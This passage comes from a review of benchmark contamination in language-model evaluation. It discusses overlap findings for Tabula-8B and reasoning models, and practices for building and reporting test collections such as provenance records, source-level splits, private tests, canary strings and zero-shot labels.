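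They then compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same test-time training, that lead almost vanished, although models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. That is plausible, but their test-time training is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it may have taught the base model some of what the other versions had learned earlier. Equal final scores don't show whether the base model gained the ability this way or already had it.

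### Tabular language models

In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-examined Tabula-8B and found that overlap and practice with a format can occur together. Tabula-8B predicts a missing value in a table row after seeing a few complete rows. Its developers trained Llama 3 8B on about 4 million tables and reported that the resulting model beat established methods for tabular data by 5 to 15 points in few-shot tests. The claim resembles those made for the language collections, because the test tables were supposed to be new.

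Gorla and Puduppully first compared the model with the simplest possible method, always predicting the most common answer. They did this for 165 datasets of three kinds:

| Kind of task | Datasets | Median lead over the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 64 | 2.5 points |
| Several classes | 55 | −0.3 points |
| Which quarter of the range a number falls in | 46 | 32.6 points |

On 65 of the datasets, the model had no lead. For example, it predicted strokes with 94.9% accuracy, but a program that always predicts "no stroke" would be just as accurate. The good overall average came mostly from the third kind of task, which includes many stock prices.

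They then searched the training tables for items from the datasets with the highest scores, and found overlap in eight of the top ten. All 753 rows of a dataset on women's employment appeared in the training tables with their answers, under slightly different column names. A set of exercise records did not appear in the training data, so a search for copied rows would have missed the overlap. Its task was to name the day of the week for a given date, and for one date they checked, 844 records in unrelated tables contained both the date and the day.

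In the stock and bitcoin tasks, the training tables included the closing prices that the model was supposed to predict. The input also often contained an adjusted closing price that was almost the same number, so a model could do well by copying it, even without having seen the row in training.

The search covered only the best results, so it can't show how common overlap was in the whole benchmark. To find out what Tabula-8B's training on tables had contributed, Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned the same Llama model on 50,000 general instructions, with no tables. On the 119 datasets with two or more classes, the original Llama averaged 47.7%, the instruction-tuned model 58.6% and Tabula-8B 63.5%.

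Llama fine-tuned on general instructions reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. This figure makes the two models look closer than they are, because the original Llama already reached 75%. Measured from that baseline, instruction tuning produced 69% of Tabula-8B's improvement over Llama. Tabula-8B still led by 4.9 percentage points, though overlap explains part of this lead. When five contaminated datasets are excluded, the share of the improvement due to instruction tuning rises to 73%.

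For the number-range tasks, they gave the instruction-tuned model 10,000 extra examples in the right format, taken from 20 other datasets. On the remaining 26, its lead over the most common answer rose from 5.6 to 25.8 points, compared with 34.0 for Tabula-8B. The rest of the difference came entirely from financial data:

| Datasets | Number | Tabula-8B | Instructions and format practice |
|---|---|---|---|
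| Stocks and other financial data | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 |
| Everything else | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

The result for the 14 other datasets is good evidence that training on millions of tables helped little with this kind of prediction beyond making the model familiar with the format. The 17.9-point lead on financial data is consistent with memorization, since the researchers found the answers to several of these tasks in the training tables. But they did not retrain Tabula-8B without those tables, so part of the lead could come from the model using the numbers in the input better.

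## Building and reporting a collection so that overlap can be checked

Outsiders found most of the overlap described so far, by comparing citations, searching texts or retraining models. The collections' builders could have prevented much of it with less work, since they handle every dataset anyway. Some overlap will remain, so builders also have to publish enough information for others to look for it.

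### Recording where each task comes from

For each task, the builder should record the dataset and its version, the older datasets it draws on, the original texts or questions, and the release date. The project page of *MTEB BR*, a 2026 collection for Brazilian Portuguese, links each task to its original dataset or paper. *MMTEB* (2025), a collection of more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, required detailed metadata, tests and a review for every dataset that contributors added.

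Recording where each dataset came from mostly takes reading time, because someone has to open the paper behind each dataset and follow its references back. The record is inadequate if this tracing stops one step too early. For example, if it lists only "SuperGLUE" as the source of BoolQ, readers can't tell that a model trained on FLAN has already been trained on the task.

Records for individual items are even more useful. If every QNLI item carried the identifier of its SQuAD question, a program could list all the shared questions without comparing any text. Such records reduce the need for text searches but don't replace them, because they would miss undocumented borrowing.

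### Splitting the sources before making tasks

Builders usually turn datasets into tasks first and divide the tasks afterwards. The reverse order is safer:

1. Give each original text or question an identifier.
2. Group all items that use it, whichever dataset they belong to.
3. Assign each whole group to training or testing.
4. Only then write the items out as tasks.

For the seven ETHOS labels, this rule would keep every comment on one side of the split. Super-NaturalInstructions applies a coarser version to whole datasets, which probably lowered test scores very little.

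It is hard to decide what counts as one source. Wikipedia is too broad, but if only identical questions count, two questions about the same sentence can end up split between training and test. For reading comprehension, treating each passage as one source is a reasonable compromise. The official splits of published datasets may also conflict, with the same source in one dataset's training set and another's test set, and the builder then has to drop the affected training items.

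### Removing duplicates within each dataset

Nearly identical items can enter a dataset separately under different identifiers, so the builder should search for near-duplicates before fixing the split. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes such a search in HellaSwag and other benchmarks. The researchers compared the text of the correct answers across all questions, allowing for small differences, and randomly removed one question from each matching pair.

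They then tested the filter with two models. One had trained on many copies of some benchmark questions and scored over 97% on them, and the other had seen none of them. Both took a test of 10,000 questions that neither had seen. If duplicates had survived the filter, the first model should have done better than the second. This check is more convincing than a count of removed items, but few builders can afford to train models for it.

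Filtering can also remove good questions. The researchers had to filter Social-i-QA, a set of questions about social situations, very aggressively to remove all the duplicates, so the number of questions removed overstates the number of duplicates.

Cleaning a published dataset also breaks comparisons with older results. When contributors to MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings, cleaned its datasets, a model's score on a sarcasm task fell from 54.1 to 46.8. If a new model is scored on the cleaned data and an old model on the original, a gap of about seven points could come from the cleaning alone.

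### Publishing versioned split files

A builder should publish the identifiers of all training, development and test items, including the sampled few-shot examples, and give the files a new version number whenever they change. A list of task names is not enough to reconstruct an experiment, as the doubt about SICK in MetaICL's lists shows.

According to *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025), the MTEB project versions the task (how the evaluation works), the dataset, the model and the code separately. It records all four versions with each result so that anyone can repeat the evaluation under the same conditions.

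Versioning takes continuous work, and it fails when maintainers change something without signalling it. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that MTEB sometimes put incompatible changes into releases numbered as small updates. Scores can also depend on the wording of the input, which versioning the data doesn't control. When the maintainers tried to reproduce published scores, the BGE models did much worse than their developers had reported until MTEB added the short prefixes these models are designed to use.

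### Keeping part of the test private

MTEB's maintainers kept some of the test datasets in RTEB private so that developers couldn't train on them. RTEB tests whether a model can find the documents that answer a query. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) lists 20 open datasets, on which anyone can rerun the evaluation, and 13 private ones, on which only the maintainers can run it. The maintainers publish a description, statistics and a few sample items for each private dataset.

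Hiding the answers alone would protect less. People can answer most test questions themselves, and a strong model can do it in minutes.

In private testing, the maintainers have to run every model, and the developers have to give them the model's weights or let them query it online. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that companies often can't share weights, and that online queries may expose the test to the company being tested.

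A private dataset can contain public data. One of RTEB's private sets comes from the public question-answering dataset TAT-QA, another combines the public sets Alpaca and FiQA with 1,300 generated pairs, and a third is part of the programming challenge CoNaLa. A model trained on the public originals may have seen much of this material.

Hugging Face suggests that a large drop in score from the open to the private datasets is a sign of overfitting, and reports that some models show such a drop. But the two sets may differ in difficulty. The model developer Octen published average scores on both for 18 models, and all 18 scored higher on the private datasets, by a median of 10 points. The private datasets were evidently easier, so a model could overfit the open ones and still show no drop.

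Octen presents the similar scores of its largest model (79.5 open, 81.6 private) as proof of true generalization. Compared with the median gap, a gap of only 2 points suggests instead that the model adapted unusually well to the open datasets. The small gap could also be a ceiling effect, since high scores leave less room for improvement. The gap would be easier to interpret if a builder wrote one new pool of items and randomly split it into open and private halves.

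Access to the private datasets caused the most serious trouble. The maintainers had promised not to publish models trained on the private data, but Octen complained that some participants could see these datasets and others couldn't. By Octen's account, core members of MTEB acknowledged this advantage. Octen had a stake in the outcome, since its model led on the open datasets while another company's led on the private ones. However, an MTEB code change that refers to the same complaint by number removed the private average from the results table and based the ranking on the open tasks alone. On November 30, 2026, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page still described the removal as temporary.

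### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary, is a long random code that appears nowhere else. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks whose builders put such a code in each task. Developers can search their training text for the code and delete the documents that contain it. Outsiders can test whether a finished model can complete the code, which would show that it was trained on a document containing it.

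Markers are easy to add, but they work only if developers cooperate. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that they don't stop a developer who wants to train on the test.

These markers are also easily lost when a dataset is added to a collection, because the conversion script copies only the question, passage and answer into a template. A builder who reuses a marked dataset should therefore add the original marker to every converted file. A model that reproduces the marker has not necessarily seen the test items, since it may have learned the marker from a web page that discusses the benchmark without including any of them.

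Leaked items without a marker can become more common when developers filter their training data for quality. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed benchmark items into ordinary documents and scored them all with four classifiers that developers use to select high-quality text. The classifier behind OLMo 2's training data ranked the benchmark items very high. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents and nearly all the leaked items are among them, the leaked items' share of the training text rises about 20-fold. The Gaperon team's own classifier did not noticeably favour benchmark items, so the effect depends on how developers build the classifier.

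### Renewing the test

Builders can also replace test items with newer ones. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe two systems that do this automatically. AntiLeakBench writes questions from facts that changed after a model's training data ended, and CoreEval replaces outdated facts in existing datasets with current ones. Builders have to repeat this work because each edition stops being new once developers collect their next training data.

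A smaller benchmark takes fewer resources to renew. *MMTEB* introduced an English benchmark, described as zero-shot, that uses only 2% of the documents in the full-scale version and ranks models in a similar order.

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that private tests prevent independent verification and that changing tests make it hard to follow progress over time. Both objections are sound, but builders can partly meet them. For private tests, they can keep an open part that anyone can rerun, and publish each private part when they retire it so that others can then check the old results.

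If a collection's tests change between editions, its builders can keep every edition and run some older models on the new one. Suppose model A scored 60 on the 2025 edition and model B scores 60 on the 2026 edition. If A scores 52 on the 2026 edition, the new test is harder for A, and B leads by 8 points. This comparison works only while A is available, and a company may withdraw or change a model it offers online. The comparison is also unfair to A if the new questions depend on knowing recent events.

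Neither reply lets outsiders check for overlap, because they can't search a training set for test items they aren't allowed to read. The people who hold a private test have to run that search themselves and report the result.

### Test data that a model can use but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but can't easily be trained on. Their idea relies on the cache that a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, builds when it processes a prompt. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and stores them in this cache. To continue the text, it needs only the cache and the last token's internal state just before the final layer. Ordinary training on a question requires its actual tokens, because the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before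 it.

The procedure would be:

1. Run each test question through a widely used "anchor" model and save the cache and the last token's state.
2. Publish these numbers with the answer in plain text, and withhold the question.
3. Translate the numbers into the internal format of the model under test, using a mapping calculated from the two models' weights.
4. Let that model generate an answer and compare it with the published one.

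Storage is one drawback. For Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 GB. Al-Lawati and colleagues reduce this to 350 MB by keeping 0.7% of it, and estimate that all of MMLU would then take about 3.7 GB. But in the research they cite, keeping 12% of the cache maintained performance, while keeping 0.7% reduced it slightly. At 12%, MMLU would need roughly 60 GB.

The protection is also uncertain. Other researchers have reconstructed prompts from caches, although this worked much less well on models with newer forms of attention, the mechanism that uses the keys and values. Llama 2 7B has the older form. A simpler attack may be to load the cache into the anchor model and ask it to repeat the question. Heavy compression might prevent this, and so might keeping the anchor model's weights secret, which Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest for sensitive data.

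A determined developer could probably also train directly on the published numbers, by holding the cache fixed and adjusting the weights to make the published answer more likely. The method therefore seems better at preventing accidental contamination than deliberate cheating.

Few-shot tests would be awkward to publish in this form. The cache for a question depends on everything before it in the prompt, so the builder would have to choose the template and the solved examples in advance. FLEX's 90 draws, with about 470 test examples each, would require about 42,300 caches per dataset. The method comes from a position paper that calls on others to develop and test it, so builders can't rely on it yet.

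### Labelling results instead of excluding models

Once a collection is public, its builder can't stop developers from training on parts of it. MTEB permits this and labels the results. Chung and colleagues define a model's zero-shot score as

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on) / (all datasets in the benchmark).

A model that trained on 2 of a benchmark's 40 datasets has a zero-shot score of 95%, the same score that e5-mistral-7b-instruct has on MTEB's English benchmark. Training on a dataset usually means using its official training split, so a low score indicates that the model trained on many of the benchmark's tasks but doesn't imply that it saw the test answers.

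The leaderboard at first showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data. This rewarded secrecy, because a model disappeared from the list if its developer admitted to using one dataset but stayed if the developer disclosed nothing. After users complained, the maintainers stopped hiding models and displayed the score as context.

MTEB's zero-shot label still depends on what developers declare. Sentence Transformers' *Evaluation with MTEB* instructs submitters to list training datasets in the model's metadata, and MTEB's code uses that list to determine whether a model counts as zero-shot and to mark contamination. In *Model metadata missing*, the leaderboard developer kardosdrur checked the top 200 models by hand and had to ask one owner for the missing information. In an MTEB discussion in January 2025, a participant proposed that companies certify that they had not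 trained on the benchmark, without revealing what they had used, which would require outsiders to trust the companies' statements.

Even an honestly reported score is coarse, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. It treats ten training examples from a dataset the same as ten thousand, and it can't account for test items that were in the base model's web training data. It counts a related dataset with a different name only if someone has recorded the relationship.

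Few-shot collections could use the same label. If MetaICL's printed task lists are correct, its NLI setting trained on SICK, one of the eight tasks meant to be unseen. Its zero-shot score, the share of those tasks left out of training, is therefore 87.5%. Counting WNLI as overlap too, because it shares a source with WSC, would lower the score to 75%. Readers who also had the results for each task could recalculate the average without SICK and WNLI.

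### What to report

Some developers already publish overlap figures for each test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the share of items flagged for overlap and the estimated gain in score. For BIG-Bench Hard, it reports that 95% of items were flagged and estimates gains of 26 to 41 points, depending on the model. Those estimates are very uncertain because only 5% of the items were left as a clean subset. For MMLU-Pro, the search flagged so much that the developers could not make a useful estimate.

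The matching rule determines what an overlap figure means. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) covers 82 datasets from PromptSource and counts a test item as contaminated if all its input fields appear in a single document. Because the paper states this rule, readers know that its figures don't show whether the answers also appear and don't include reworded copies.

A report also has to name the training data that was searched, because the same benchmark can be fairly clean for one base model and badly contaminated for another. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* searched the training data of the first Llama model and flagged more than half of the items, on average, in 8 of 13 benchmarks. In the Pile, another training corpus, the share was around half or higher for only four.

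Here is how a complete entry could look for an enlarged version of the invented dataset BioTrueFalse:

| What to report | Entry for BioTrueFalse |
|---|---|
| Version and size | Version 1.2, 800 test statements, split file published |
| Sources | A school biology exam and newly written statements |
| Related training tasks | SchoolQuiz (same exam), BoolQ (same answer format), ARC (similar subject) |
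| Text searched | All seen tasks and the base model's public pre-training data |
| Matching method | Exact match, 8-gram coverage above 50%, and the ten nearest embeddings, followed by human review |
| Test of the search | Found 164 of 200 planted paraphrases (82%) |
| Confirmed overlap | 120 statements (15%): 90 with the answer in SchoolQuiz, 30 in pre-training text without the answer |
| Score on all 800 items | 60.0 with direct fine-tuning, 70.5 with upstream training |
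| Score on the 680 clean items | 60.0 with direct fine-tuning, 67.5 with upstream training |
| Gain on clean items | 7.5 points (95% interval 3.7 to 11.3) |
| All items, retrained without SchoolQuiz | 67.0, a gain of 7.0 points |
| Claim | A new task of a familiar kind |

The collection's full task list would give the sources of every other task in the same way.

The gain is 10.5 points on all items but only 7.5 on the clean items. Retraining without SchoolQuiz gives a similar result on the full test, so it is unlikely that the clean items were simply easier to improve on. Because the model had practised yes/no answers on BoolQ and science questions on ARC, these results can't support a claim about a new kind of task.

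A reader can also estimate how many overlapping statements the search missed. The search found 82% of the planted paraphrases. If it found the same share of the real overlap, there were about 146 overlapping statements, and 26 of them are still in the clean subset. Upstream training raised the score on the 120 confirmed statements by 27.5 points. If it raised the score on the 26 missed statements by the same amount, the gain on truly clean items would be about 6.7 points.
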